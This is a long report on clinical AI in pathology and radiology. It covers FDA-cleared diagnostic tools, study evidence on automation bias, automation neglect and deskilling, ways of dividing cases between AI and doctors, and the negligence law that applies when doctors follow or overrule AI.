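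In *AI/ML in Digital Pathology and the Software-as-an-IVD Paradigm*, the regulatory consultancy Innolitics counted 51 AI devices in pathology and neighbouring fields, compared with roughly 1,230 in radiology. The FDA reviews pathology software as a laboratory test, in a different office from radiology AI, and Innolitics says the two offices expect different evidence.

### Finding cancer in prostate biopsies

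In September 2021, Paige Prostate became the first AI that the FDA authorised to point out likely cancer in prostate biopsies. A biopsy contains several thin cores of tissue, and a small cancer may occupy a tiny part of one core. The pathologist must examine the whole slide and reach a decision before switching the AI on, according to Innolitics' *Paige Prostate*, which reproduces the FDA's summary. If the software classifies the slide as suspicious, it marks the single point most likely to be cancer, and a pathologist who saw no cancer looks again. Grading the cancer remains the pathologist's job.

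Sixteen pathologists, 14 of them generalists, read 527 slides with and without the software. With it, each detected cancer on about 12 more of the 171 cancer slides on average, a rise in sensitivity of 7.3 percentage points, and their specificity did not change significantly. The FDA pointed out that the study had not tested the effect on patients' final diagnoses, which usually depend on several biopsy samples, so a pathologist who misses cancer on one slide may find it on another.

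Ibex's Galen Second Read, which the FDA cleared in January 2025, has an even narrower role, analysing only biopsies that a pathologist has already called benign. In the main study, described in the FDA's clearance documents (2025), 12 pathologists at four sites read 772 slides. Their sensitivity rose from 90.5% to 93.9%, and their specificity fell from 91.1% to 87.9%.

The pathologists had missed cancer or suspicious tissue 113 times, counting each pathologist's reading of each slide separately. With the software they corrected 41 of these misses, but they also changed 36 correct benign readings to incorrect ones. The benefit evidently depended on the pathologist as well as the software. One pathologist corrected eight of nine misses and reversed 11 of 86 correct readings, while another corrected none of six misses and reversed no correct readings.

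Galen could also create a lot of work. In a separate study of 347 patients whose biopsies pathologists had called benign, it wrongly flagged 8.4% of slides without cancer. But each patient has several slides, and one false alarm is enough to reopen the case, so 53% of the patients who really had no cancer had at least one flagged slide. If false alarms were independent, nine slides per patient would produce roughly that figure. A pathologist can dismiss many flags quickly, but some will need an extra stain or a colleague's opinion.

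Neither product replaces the pathologist's first reading, and the rules for this class of software make that hard to change. They require the label to state that the software is an adjunct, meaning a supplement to the pathologist's own examination. A company that wanted its software to report biopsies as benign without a pathologist would need a different kind of authorisation.

### Signing a prediction

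Some newer tools predict how an already diagnosed cancer will progress. ArteraAI Prostate, authorised in July 2025, estimates the risk that a man's prostate cancer will spread to distant parts of the body within ten years. The pathologist diagnoses the cancer and chooses the slide with the highest grade. The software then analyses an image of that slide and assigns the patient to a risk group, which can help a doctor choose between treating the cancer and monitoring it.

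A prediction needs a different kind of study, because nobody can check it until years later. Artera used old slides from 886 men, with a median follow-up of 8.2 years, according to Innolitics' *AI in the Pathology Lab* (2026). The ten-year risk of spread was 28.1% in the high-risk group, 6.6% in the intermediate group and 3.3% in the low-risk group. Within the low-risk group, the risk was 9.0% for African American men and 2.9% for other men. The FDA warned doctors that the 9.0% estimate came from a study with only 72 African American patients.

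A similar product for breast cancer, ArteraAI Breast, followed in May 2026. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* reports that, among 1,271 patients, the ten-year risk of spread was 16.6% in the high-risk group and 2.8% in the low-risk group. Four-fifths of the patients came from one site, so the result is weaker evidence about other hospitals than a more evenly spread sample of that size would be.

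The company also tested whether the software produced the same result when laboratories scanned the same slides repeatedly. Three laboratories each scanned samples from 50 patients five times. With one model of scanner, 48 of the 50 samples stayed in the same risk group every time. One of the other two was close to the dividing line between groups, and was classed as high risk in nine scans and low risk in six. That patient's choice of treatment could have depended on which laboratory scanned the sample, or on which day.

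For both Artera products, a pathologist must confirm that the image contains cancer, approve the report and release it to the treating doctor. The pathologist can check that the laboratory uploaded the right slide and that the scan is sharp, but cannot tell from the tissue whether the risk is 28% or 15%. Signing this report is therefore different from signing a diagnosis, because the pathologist vouches for the process but takes the number largely on trust from the maker's study, much as a doctor does with a blood test.

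### What the laboratory director has to check

US federal rules require every clinical laboratory to have a director, often a pathologist, who answers for the quality of its tests. Before a laboratory reports patients' results from an FDA-cleared test, it must verify that it can match the manufacturer's figures for accuracy and precision. If it modifies the test or builds its own, it must establish those figures itself. The director can delegate this work but remains responsible for it.

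Pathology and radiology have different rules for using AI software with a new scanner. The FDA cleared Galen for use with one Philips scanner. A laboratory that ran it on images from another make would have modified the test, and its director would have to show that the test still worked. US law has no direct counterpart requiring a radiology department to test cleared software on its own images before using it. In the hospital example from the first section, new X-ray machines caused the software to miss nodules, and only its maker was checking it.

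Local tests have limits, though. The College of American Pathologists recommends that laboratories use at least 60 cases to validate slide scanning for diagnosis. That many would probably expose a badly adjusted scanner, but would be far too few to show whether software misses a rare cancer. No laboratory could repeat Artera's ten-year study before using the software.

The director matters even more when the laboratory builds its own AI. The FDA had long claimed authority over laboratory-developed tests, which a laboratory designs and uses itself, but had mostly not enforced it. In 2024 it issued a rule to phase in enforcement. Laboratory groups sued, and in March 2025 a federal court in Texas struck the rule down because it found that such tests are professional services, not devices. The FDA withdrew the rule that September.

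A hospital laboratory that trains an algorithm on its own slides, and uses it only for its own reports, now has a stronger argument that it doesn't need FDA clearance. The argument could still fail, because the court case was about laboratory tests in general, and the FDA regulates slide-analysis software such as Paige Prostate as a device in its own right. A laboratory that sold its algorithm to other hospitals would have a much weaker argument.

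Laboratories may also want to use commercial software that the FDA has not cleared for diagnosis. Ibex said in early 2025 that its prostate product was cleared in the US and its other products were for research use only. A laboratory that wanted to use a research-only product for patients would have to validate it as its own test. If the software then missed a cancer, the maker could point to the research-only label, and the laboratory would have trouble shifting the blame to the maker.

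The Association for Molecular Pathology, a professional society, was among the groups that sued the FDA, and argued that designing and interpreting these tests is part of medical practice. Freidson's theory of professional dominance would predict this position, since such an argument keeps outsiders from judging the profession's methods. The position also has a practical basis, because a laboratory can adapt a test to its patients faster than a regulator can review it. The drawback is that the same small group may build the algorithm, decide that it works and sign the reports.

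### Whose work the software takes

The comparison with radiology depends on the part of pathology, because tissue biopsies and cervical smears already had different divisions of labour before software arrived.

| | Radiology | Tissue pathology | Cervical smears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the software locally | The hospital, if it chooses to | The laboratory, under its director | The laboratory, under its director |
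| Who signs | A radiologist in nearly all cases | A pathologist | A pathologist for abnormal smears; normal ones may need no doctor |
| Whose work the software takes | In some breast screening, the second radiologist's | So far, almost nobody's | The cytotechnologist's |

Digitisation has so far added work in tissue pathology. Laboratory staff have to load the scanner, and the FDA's summary for AISight Dx makes them and the pathologist responsible for ensuring that an image of every slide reaches the system in acceptable quality. A missing image could lead to a missed cancer, just as a misread one could.

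Pathologists, like radiologists, say there are too few of them. In 2026, 126 members of the College of American Pathologists lobbied Congress for better payment and help with staffing. A shortage gives laboratories a reason to want software that can read benign biopsies without a pathologist, but nothing the FDA has authorised for prostate biopsies does that. For now, a laboratory that buys Paige Prostate or Galen needs as many pathologists as before, and perhaps slightly more of their time.

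## Does a specialist's check catch the AI's mistakes?

Nearly every rule on medical AI assumes that the software may be wrong but that a doctor's review makes it safe. This is true only if the doctor notices the error, has grounds to disagree with the software, has time to look into the disagreement, and is skilled enough to judge the image without help.

Doctors who check an AI's output may accept it even when other evidence shows it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias. They may also ignore good advice, in which case the hospital pays for an AI that makes no difference to patients.

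### When the AI is wrong

In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues published the best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology, *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a rating presented as an AI system's. The first ten of these ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

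Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The figure fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a rating that was too high. When the rating was too low, experts were misled as easily as everyone else, according to *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*. A rating that is too low is more dangerous, because a woman whose mammogram looks harmless may have no further tests.

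As Diagnostic Imaging noted, the experiment did not test how readers performed without AI. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to rate anyway, so the wrong suggestions may not explain the whole drop.

A study published in July 2026 did make that comparison, using a commercial AI product. Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers examine mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the test set of 60 cases included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The readers found a median of 71% of these cancers (about ten) unaided and 39% (between five and six) with the AI. They had a median of 14 years' experience, according to *Automation bias in action*, an abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues of what appears to be the same study.

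The readers handled false alarms much better. On healthy women's mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, they were right 39% of the time with AI and 21% without it. A reader can examine a mark and reject it, but a missed cancer, like an omission from a drafted report, is harder to catch. Eye tracking also showed that the readers' eyes paused slightly less often, and for slightly less time, on the cancers the AI had missed.

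The same shift of attention can help when the AI is right. In a 2025 study led by Jessie Gommers, radiologists with AI support looked longer at the areas the AI had flagged and less at the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. The Radiological Society of North America reported in *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) that they also detected cancer more accurately. A radiologist who looks less at unmarked tissue will find more cancers as long as the AI marks most of them, but will be more likely to miss the ones it doesn't mark.

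### Three departments in one hospital

Radiologists trusted the AI too much in these experiments, but radiologists at work have often trusted it too little. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, spent more than 500 hours observing 40 radiologists in three departments of a large US teaching hospital, starting in January 2019. They recorded over 1,000 diagnoses. One department looked for lung cancer on CT scans, another for breast cancer on mammograms, and the third estimated the age of children's bones from hand X-rays, which helps doctors decide whether to treat a child with growth hormone.

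Each of the three departments had an AI tool, based on neural networks, that had good published results but gave no reasons for its output. The radiologists formed an opinion before looking at the AI's result, and in most cases the two differed. Only the lung radiologists regularly changed their minds.

They did so after what Lebovitz and colleagues call "AI interrogation practices". When the software circled a spot that a radiologist had not considered a nodule, the radiologist zoomed in and scrolled through the neighbouring slices to see whether it continued, like a blood vessel, or stopped abruptly, like a nodule. The radiologist could also adjust the contrast or look at an older scan. In one case the software marked three spots that a radiologist had passed over. The radiologist checked them, rejected one and added the other two to the report.

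The breast radiologists mostly dismissed the AI's marks after a quick look. Each evaluated over 100 patients on a typical day, at less than three minutes per case, and after years of unhelpful marks they expected little from the AI. "I blow so many things off," one said. They also disregarded the AI when it didn't mark an area that worried them. One woman came back for more images because of such an area, and a second radiologist judged it benign. Taking the AI into account might have spared her the extra tests, though without long-term follow-up nobody could be sure the area was harmless.

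The bone-age radiologists had a different problem. They compared each X-ray with a textbook that shows one standard image for each year of age, but the software gave answers such as 11 years and 8 months. When the software disagreed with them, they could only look again at the same X-ray and textbook. One radiologist judged a boy to be between 8 and 9, saw the software's estimate of nearly 10, looked again and kept the original answer.

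The departments' attitudes to AI did not differ noticeably. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three likely reasons for the lung group's behaviour: the tool reduced a doubt the radiologists already had, they had enough time to investigate, and a CT scan gave them plenty of other evidence to check. With only three departments, the study can't show which of these mattered most. It shows that the lung radiologists took the AI's results seriously, but not that they became more accurate.

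The findings are consistent with the conditions for a useful check. The breast radiologists lacked time, and the bone-age radiologists lacked grounds for settling a disagreement. Lebovitz and colleagues argue that when doctors open the AI's result but blindly accept or ignore it, the arrangement is closer to automation than collaboration.

### What counts as a mistake?

Nobody can say that a doctor has caught an AI's mistake without knowing the right answer. Developers call this answer the "ground truth" and train and test their software against it, but it is often just the opinion of other doctors. Lebovitz and colleagues, citing their own 2021 study, write that many such standards rest on expert judgements with little outside confirmation. As with the pathologists' diagnoses described earlier, some of those judgements may be wrong.

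*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), a large experiment on chest X-rays, shows how researchers make one of these standards. Five experienced chest radiologists each estimated the probability that a patient had a given abnormality. The researchers averaged the five estimates and counted the abnormality as present if the average was above 50%. For example, estimates of 80%, 70%, 50%, 40% and 20% average 52%, so the abnormality counts as present, although only two of the five radiologists thought it more likely than not. If the third radiologist had said 40%, the average would have been exactly 50% and the abnormality would have counted as absent.

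The researchers had little choice about how to set the standard, because some conditions, such as an enlarged heart, can be confirmed only by imaging, surgery or an autopsy. Where a definitive test exists, doctors order it mainly for patients whose X-ray already looks suspicious. Agarwal and colleagues also tried other standards, which agreed with the original in at least 88.9% of cases and did not change the main results.

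Breast screening has a firmer standard, because researchers can wait to see whether a woman develops cancer. The Nottingham study used three years of follow-up to confirm that a mammogram was normal, but a radiologist at work can't wait that long.

### Why a good second opinion may not help

Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists and gave them X-rays of 324 past patients. Sometimes the radiologists saw only the X-ray, and sometimes they also saw the patient's clinical history, the AI's estimated probability of each abnormality, or both. The AI on its own was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Yet giving radiologists its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average, and slowed them down by about 4%. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved their accuracy.

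The radiologists moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's. Their estimates improved when the AI gave an abnormality a very low probability and got worse when its prediction was uncertain, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

Agarwal and colleagues measured how far the radiologists departed from the best use of the information. Their model can be written in terms of odds, the probability that the patient has the disease divided by the probability that the patient does not:

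odds after seeing the AI = (own odds)^d × (strength of the AI's evidence)^b

A person who correctly weighed their own opinion and the AI's would have d = 1 and b = 1. The radiologists had d = 0.88 and b = 0.26, so they gave nearly full weight to their own opinion but far too little to the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect.

Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of disease, or odds of 0.25. The AI gives a result eight times as common in patients with the disease as in patients without it. If this evidence is independent of what the radiologist saw, the odds should rise to 0.25 × 8 = 2, a probability of 67%. With the weights from the experiment, the odds rise only to about 0.51, a probability of 34%.

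Underweighting alone cannot explain the results, because a radiologist who moves too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the truth. Radiologists also made a second error by treating the AI's estimate as independent evidence, even though it was based on the same X-ray they had read. If a faint shadow has already made a radiologist suspicious, an AI estimate based on the same shadow adds less than it seems to. When the AI put the chance of an abnormality between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their own estimates, although accounting for the overlap would have meant lowering them.

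This is how a doctor with AI can do worse than AI alone. Suppose an AI reads 1,000 images and gets 900 right. A doctor who reviews them corrects 40 of its 100 errors but also overrules it on 60 of the 900 it had right. The final score is 880. A check improves the total only if

share of AI errors corrected × number of AI errors > share of correct results overruled × number of correct results

When the AI makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, the doctor's check reduces errors only if the doctor is more than nine times as likely to overrule the AI when it is wrong as when it is right. This threshold rises as the AI improves, reaching 19 times at 50 errors in 1,000.

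This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but a hospital might accept several unnecessary scans to find one more cancer. The radiologists in the experiment behaved as though a false alarm was about half as bad as a miss, judging by which patients they chose to follow up.

The same thing has happened outside imaging. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, now a very old model. The doctors scored 76% with it and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

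Other studies have found that AI assistance helps. In one, described in *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, 61 readers examined 360 prostate MRI scans. With AI, their sensitivity rose from 94.3% to 96.8% and their specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, 48% of the radiologists did better with AI, but neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit. A 2026 paper by Daniel Martin, which Agarwal and colleagues cite, found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own ability more accurately.

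### Does the skill last?

A doctor who can catch an AI's mistakes today may become worse at it after relying on the AI for several years. The best evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths. AI software marks possible growths on the video as they appear. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

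In 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues reported that the unaided detection rate at Polish centres fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they introduced this software. The study compared 795 unaided colonoscopies from before its introduction with 648 from afterwards, when the date determined whether doctors used it for an examination, according to Zhou (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The Hospitalist reports that the rate fell at every centre, though by very different amounts.

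The study had no control group, so something else may have changed at the same time. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports that the doctors' detection rate with AI was 25.3%, lower than their unaided rate before the software arrived. Either the doctors had lost so much skill that the AI could not make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but patients can differ in other ways.

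A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so its figures are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

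| Share of examinations with a finding | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish doctors (any adenoma) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Experienced Norwegian doctors (polyp of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced Norwegian doctors (polyp of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they were using it. Afterwards neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start, once the researchers had allowed for differences between patients.

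The Norwegian trial has the stronger design, but it doesn't settle the question. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The trial also left out the smallest polyps, where a doctor's attention might slip first. In an earlier randomised trial described by Sánchez, more of the AI's benefit came from adenomas of 5 mm or less than from those of 6 to 9 mm.

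Another group, whose long-term study of colonoscopy appeared in 2025, also saw no loss of skill. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), they say that doctors with high detection rates kept their improved performance in examinations without AI. But these doctors alternated between working with and without AI, so it is hard to tell from the study how much of the improvement they had learned from the AI and how much came from its help at the time.

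Some loss of unaided skill might be acceptable if the AI were always available and its gains in detection exceeded the doctor's losses. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US Veterans Health Administration hospitals found higher detection with AI at every level of skill. But a doctor who must catch what the AI misses needs the unaided skill that might be fading.

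Among radiologists, the worry is greatest for trainees. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* points out that when software moves an emergency scan to the top of the list, the trainee knows from the alert what to look for before seeing the scan. A trainee who rarely searches an unmarked scan may never learn to search one well, and nobody would notice a decline because the skill had never developed.

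### Dividing the cases

If doctors combine their own opinion with the AI's so badly, a hospital might do better to give each case to one or the other. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to assign cases when checking for airspace opacity, cloudy areas on a chest X-ray that can mean fluid, pus or blood in the lung. For each case, a hospital could use the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's estimate. The researchers set the cost of a radiologist's reading at $10 and treated the AI as free.

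Whether the AI or a radiologist should decide a case depends on how much harm a missed abnormality does. If a miss costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If a miss is very costly, a radiologist should be involved in 51% of cases, usually without seeing the AI's estimate. Dividing cases this way would lead to fewer harmful errors than giving every case to a radiologist, and save $4.90 a case in radiologists' time.

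This works because the AI's estimate shows in advance where it is likely to be right. When the AI put the chance of an abnormality below 20%, radiologists did better with its help than without it, but the AI did better still on its own. When the AI was unsure, radiologists did better than it did, and seeing its estimate made them less accurate. If radiologists weighed the evidence correctly, the best policy would send many more cases to a radiologist using AI.

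Real chest X-rays are harder to divide between an AI and radiologists because one film can show several abnormalities, while the calculation considers only one at a time. The film described in the first section, for example, has both a pneumothorax and a faint nodule. If the AI's result is confident for the pneumothorax but uncertain for the nodule, a radiologist still has to look at the film, so dividing the work saves little time. Dividing cases makes most sense where there is one main question, as in breast screening, where the Swedish trial used the AI's score to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram.

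Pranav Rajpurkar, one of Agarwal's co-authors, and Eric Topol, a cardiologist, argued in a 2025 editorial that AI and radiologists should have separate roles, as described in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). According to Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology*, their options include dividing the cases between AI and radiologists, having AI collect the patient's history before the radiologist interprets the scan, and having AI draft the report afterwards. In the last two, the radiologist still reads the image without a competing AI interpretation.

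Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that the evidence on these biases comes from fairly narrow tools, and that the findings might differ for models able to detect many conditions at once. He has a commercial interest in such models through his company, a2z Radiology AI, but the point is reasonable. A radiologist could ask a newer model why it flagged a nodule, which nobody could do with the tools that Lebovitz and colleagues observed. But an articulate explanation might also make a wrong answer more convincing.

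### Can hospitals improve the check?

The simplest remedy is to have the doctor read first. The AI's output can't influence an opinion formed before the doctor sees it. In the German screening study, the "safety net" alerts came after the radiologist's own reading. If such software misses a cancer, it gives no alert and the radiologist's finding stands.

Doctors who read a scan before seeing the AI's result may still not use the AI well. All three departments in the Lebovitz study worked in that order, and doctors in two of them rarely changed their minds. The estimates of automation neglect come partly from 35 radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment who gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. Hospitals may also find it hard to enforce this order, since a busy radiologist can save time by looking at the AI's result first.

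After the mammogram experiment, Dratsch suggested to RSNA that showing how confident the AI is might help doctors decide when to trust it. But radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment saw the AI's probabilities, and they did worse when those probabilities were uncertain. A hospital might get better results by hiding mid-range estimates, though Agarwal and colleagues did not test that as a working system.

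Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the AI, have had mixed results. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI, then with AI and heatmaps. The researchers had secretly changed 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. With heatmaps, automation bias among junior radiologists fell from 41.7% to 20.0%, but about one in five of the altered ratings still misled readers. The heatmaps always came last, so practice may account for some of the improvement. In an earlier randomised study, covered in *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, biased AI predictions lowered doctors' accuracy by about 9 to 11 percentage points, and explanations did not prevent this.

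Training has not solved the problem either, though it may have reduced the number of mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues gave their radiologists written instructions, a video, 50 example cases and a comprehension test. Sánchez describes a trial in which bad advice from a model misled even doctors who had been trained to use AI. Useful training would probably have to tell radiologists how often they were right when they overruled the AI, which few could work out from memory.

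Dratsch also suggested making doctors feel accountable for their decisions. Agarwal and colleagues offered some radiologists a chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy, but the offer made no significant difference. Fear of a lawsuit is a stronger motive than $120, but greater effort may not help much if the difficulty is in judging how far to trust an AI's opinion.

A second check works best when the second reader has not seen the AI's result. Readers using AI in the Nottingham study missed about 61% of the cancers that the AI had missed. If two such readers made their mistakes independently, both would miss about 37% of those cancers. The true figure would be higher, because two people looking at the same unmarked image are likely to overlook the same things.

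*Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a safer arrangement in routine breast screening. Two people read each mammogram as usual, and if both judged it normal but the AI flagged it as suspicious, a third person decided. This arrangement found between 0.7 and 1.6 extra cancers per 1,000 women with few extra recalls. But it added to radiologists' work, which most hospitals buy AI to reduce. In a simulation of another arrangement, the AI's reading counted as the second one only if it agreed with the first human reader. Up to 87% of mammograms then needed no second human reading, but if the first reader and the AI both missed a cancer, no second person would catch it.

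### Do experiments exaggerate reliance on AI?

Radiologists in an experiment know that no patient will suffer if they are wrong. Dratsch and colleagues also made their AI look perfect for ten cases and then had it fail in 30% of the rest, far more often than a hospital would tolerate. At work, a radiologist would soon learn not to trust such a product. This objection has some force, because the breast radiologists whom Lebovitz and colleagues observed had learned not to trust theirs.

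It applies less well to the chest X-ray experiment. Agarwal and colleagues compared their participants with the radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients and found no discernible difference in accuracy, so the participants seem to have tried about as hard as radiologists do at work.

Experiments can also understate the problem. Researchers include many cancers in their test sets, because otherwise they would need thousands of mammograms. In a North American screening programme, only about 0.4% of women have cancer, according to an editorial by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025). People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. A radiologist who has just seen 200 normal mammograms, all of which the AI also marked normal, may be less alert to a cancer the AI has missed than someone in a laboratory who expects a cancer every few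 minutes.

Some evidence also comes from ordinary practice. The 107 American radiologists described earlier found a smaller share of cancers when they used the old detection software. The large screening studies in Sweden and Germany had better results with modern AI, but they measured how many cancers the programme found overall. That number can rise even if radiologists rarely catch the cancers the AI misses.

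The experiments and the fieldwork are easier to reconcile if radiologists' reliance on AI depends on how good it seems. They ignored a product that had wasted their time for years but followed one that had just been right ten times in a row. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* also covers a supporting study, in which 30 radiologists and trainees read chest X-rays. A more accurate AI improved their performance and made them more likely to accept its suggestions.

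Doctors may catch a smaller share of AI errors as the software improves. Suppose an early product makes 10 errors per 1,000 scans and radiologists catch 70% of them, leaving 3 uncaught. A later product makes only 2 errors per 1,000 scans, but radiologists have come to trust it and catch only 40%, leaving 1.2. Patients are safer with the later product because it makes fewer errors, even though radiologists catch a smaller share of them.

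## When is a doctor at fault for following or overruling AI?

A radiologist who misses a cancer that the AI also missed has made a mistake, and so has one who dismisses a correct warning. To get compensation in England, Germany or the United States, the patient has to prove that the doctor was negligent, not just mistaken. Courts have so far said very little about what counts as negligence when a doctor uses AI.

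### The four parts of a negligence claim

A patient has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, that the doctor breached it by falling below the standard of care, that the patient suffered harm, and that the breach caused it. Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026), a policy paper from an organisation that supports doctors facing claims, describes a hypothetical case. A 64-year-old man has had a dry cough for three months. AI screens his chest X-ray and highlights nothing. A radiologist, reassured by this, reports no significant abnormality, and his general practitioner treats him for reflux. Six months later he has lung cancer that has spread to his bones, and he dies within months. The first X-ray turns out to show an abnormality that should have led to more tests.

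The duty is easy to prove, because a radiologist who reports a patient's X-ray owes that patient care even if they never meet.

Most of the argument would be about whether the radiologist breached the standard of care, which is what a reasonably careful doctor would have done in the same situation. English courts apply a test from the 1957 case of Bolam. Under this test, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what the doctor did as proper (Berz, 2026, *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*). In the 1997 case of Bolitho, the House of Lords held that this opinion must also have a logical basis. The radiologist therefore could not win just by showing that colleagues also skim X-rays the AI has cleared, since a court might find the habit illogical. The AI's miss could still help the defence, as a sign that the abnormality was hard to see.

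The patient, or his family, must then prove that the breach probably caused the harm. If earlier treatment would have saved 40 in 100 such patients, it probably would not have saved this man, though his family might still win compensation for months of avoidable pain. AI can make causation harder to prove. A patient who claims that the doctor should have used AI, or used it properly, must show what it would have found. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a law firm's summary of guidance from a group of legal experts, notes that this finding may be hard to reconstruct. If the hospital has since updated the software, it might give a different answer for the same X-ray.

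American and German courts use much the same framework but decide breach differently. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) explains that in the United States a lay jury often chooses between experts hired by the two sides, while German courts appoint their own experts, whose opinions are often decisive. The American standard may also be changing. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025) describes how the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence many courts, moved in 2024 away from a standard based on customary practice and towards one based on reasonable care. Where courts adopt this, doing what most doctors do will protect a doctor less.

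### When the AI recommends unusual treatment

The best-known analysis of a doctor's legal position is *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, by three law professors, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019). They set out eight scenarios in a table, based on whether the AI recommends the usual treatment or an unusual one, whether the recommendation is right, and whether the doctor follows it. In their example, an AI recommends a dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. They assume that there are two possible doses and only one is right for her.

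| AI recommends | Is it right for her? | Doctor follows the AI | Doctor rejects the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual dose | Yes | No harm | Harm; doctor liable |
| Usual dose | No | Harm; doctor not liable | No harm |
| Unusual dose | Yes | No harm | Harm; doctor not liable |
| Unusual dose | No | Harm; doctor liable | No harm |

The doctor is liable only when an unusual dose harms the patient. A doctor who cared only about avoiding lawsuits would therefore give the usual dose, whatever the AI recommended. Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes Price and colleagues, who concluded that the safest use of AI was as a "confirmatory tool". They also recognized that an AI that is better than doctors will sometimes disagree with them, and that patients lose most of the benefit if doctors ignore it whenever it does.

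Two of the results could change once AI becomes part of the standard of care. A doctor who rejected a correct recommendation for an unusual dose, and harmed the patient with the usual one, could be liable. A doctor who followed an incorrect recommendation for an unusual dose could argue that any careful oncologist would have done the same. The change would probably be gradual, because courts tend to protect a doctor who follows an older practice while respectable colleagues still support it. Gerke told Medical Economics in October 2025 that using AI for confirmation was still safest "for now", but that jurors might come to see following AI as the reasonable choice.

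The scheme fits treatment better than diagnosis. An oncologist can look up the usual dose, but a radiologist can't look up whether a particular X-ray shows cancer. A radiologist who overrules the AI and misses a nodule therefore can't defend the report by pointing to a guideline, and has to argue that a careful radiologist could have read the same film the same way. This leaves radiologists with less of a safe option than the table suggests.

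### When must a doctor use AI, or follow it?

A doctor could also be negligent for not using AI at all. Clyde & Co reports that the taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who does not use an AI system effective at identifying tumours. If the radiologist's reasons for not using it don't withstand logical analysis, they may be found negligent under Bolitho even if many colleagues do the same.

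Berz argues that accuracy alone should not create a duty to use AI. An AI that is better than the average doctor may not be better than the doctor in court. In the chest X-ray experiment described in the previous section, for example, some radiologists were more accurate than the AI. Before such a duty arose, Berz would require regulatory approval, enough information for doctors to judge where the tool works, and endorsement by a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance to the health service in England. Once these conditions were met, a doctor who did not use the tool would need a better reason than a general dislike of the software, such as a patient very different from those it was designed for.

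Berz thinks doctors can have a duty to follow a particular AI result only if they can understand, in clinical terms, why the AI produced it. Much current software would fail this test. The bone-age tool in the hospital study gave an age without reasons, and heatmaps have had mixed results in experiments. If courts adopted Berz's view, radiologists would be free to overrule many of today's products as long as they did so carefully.

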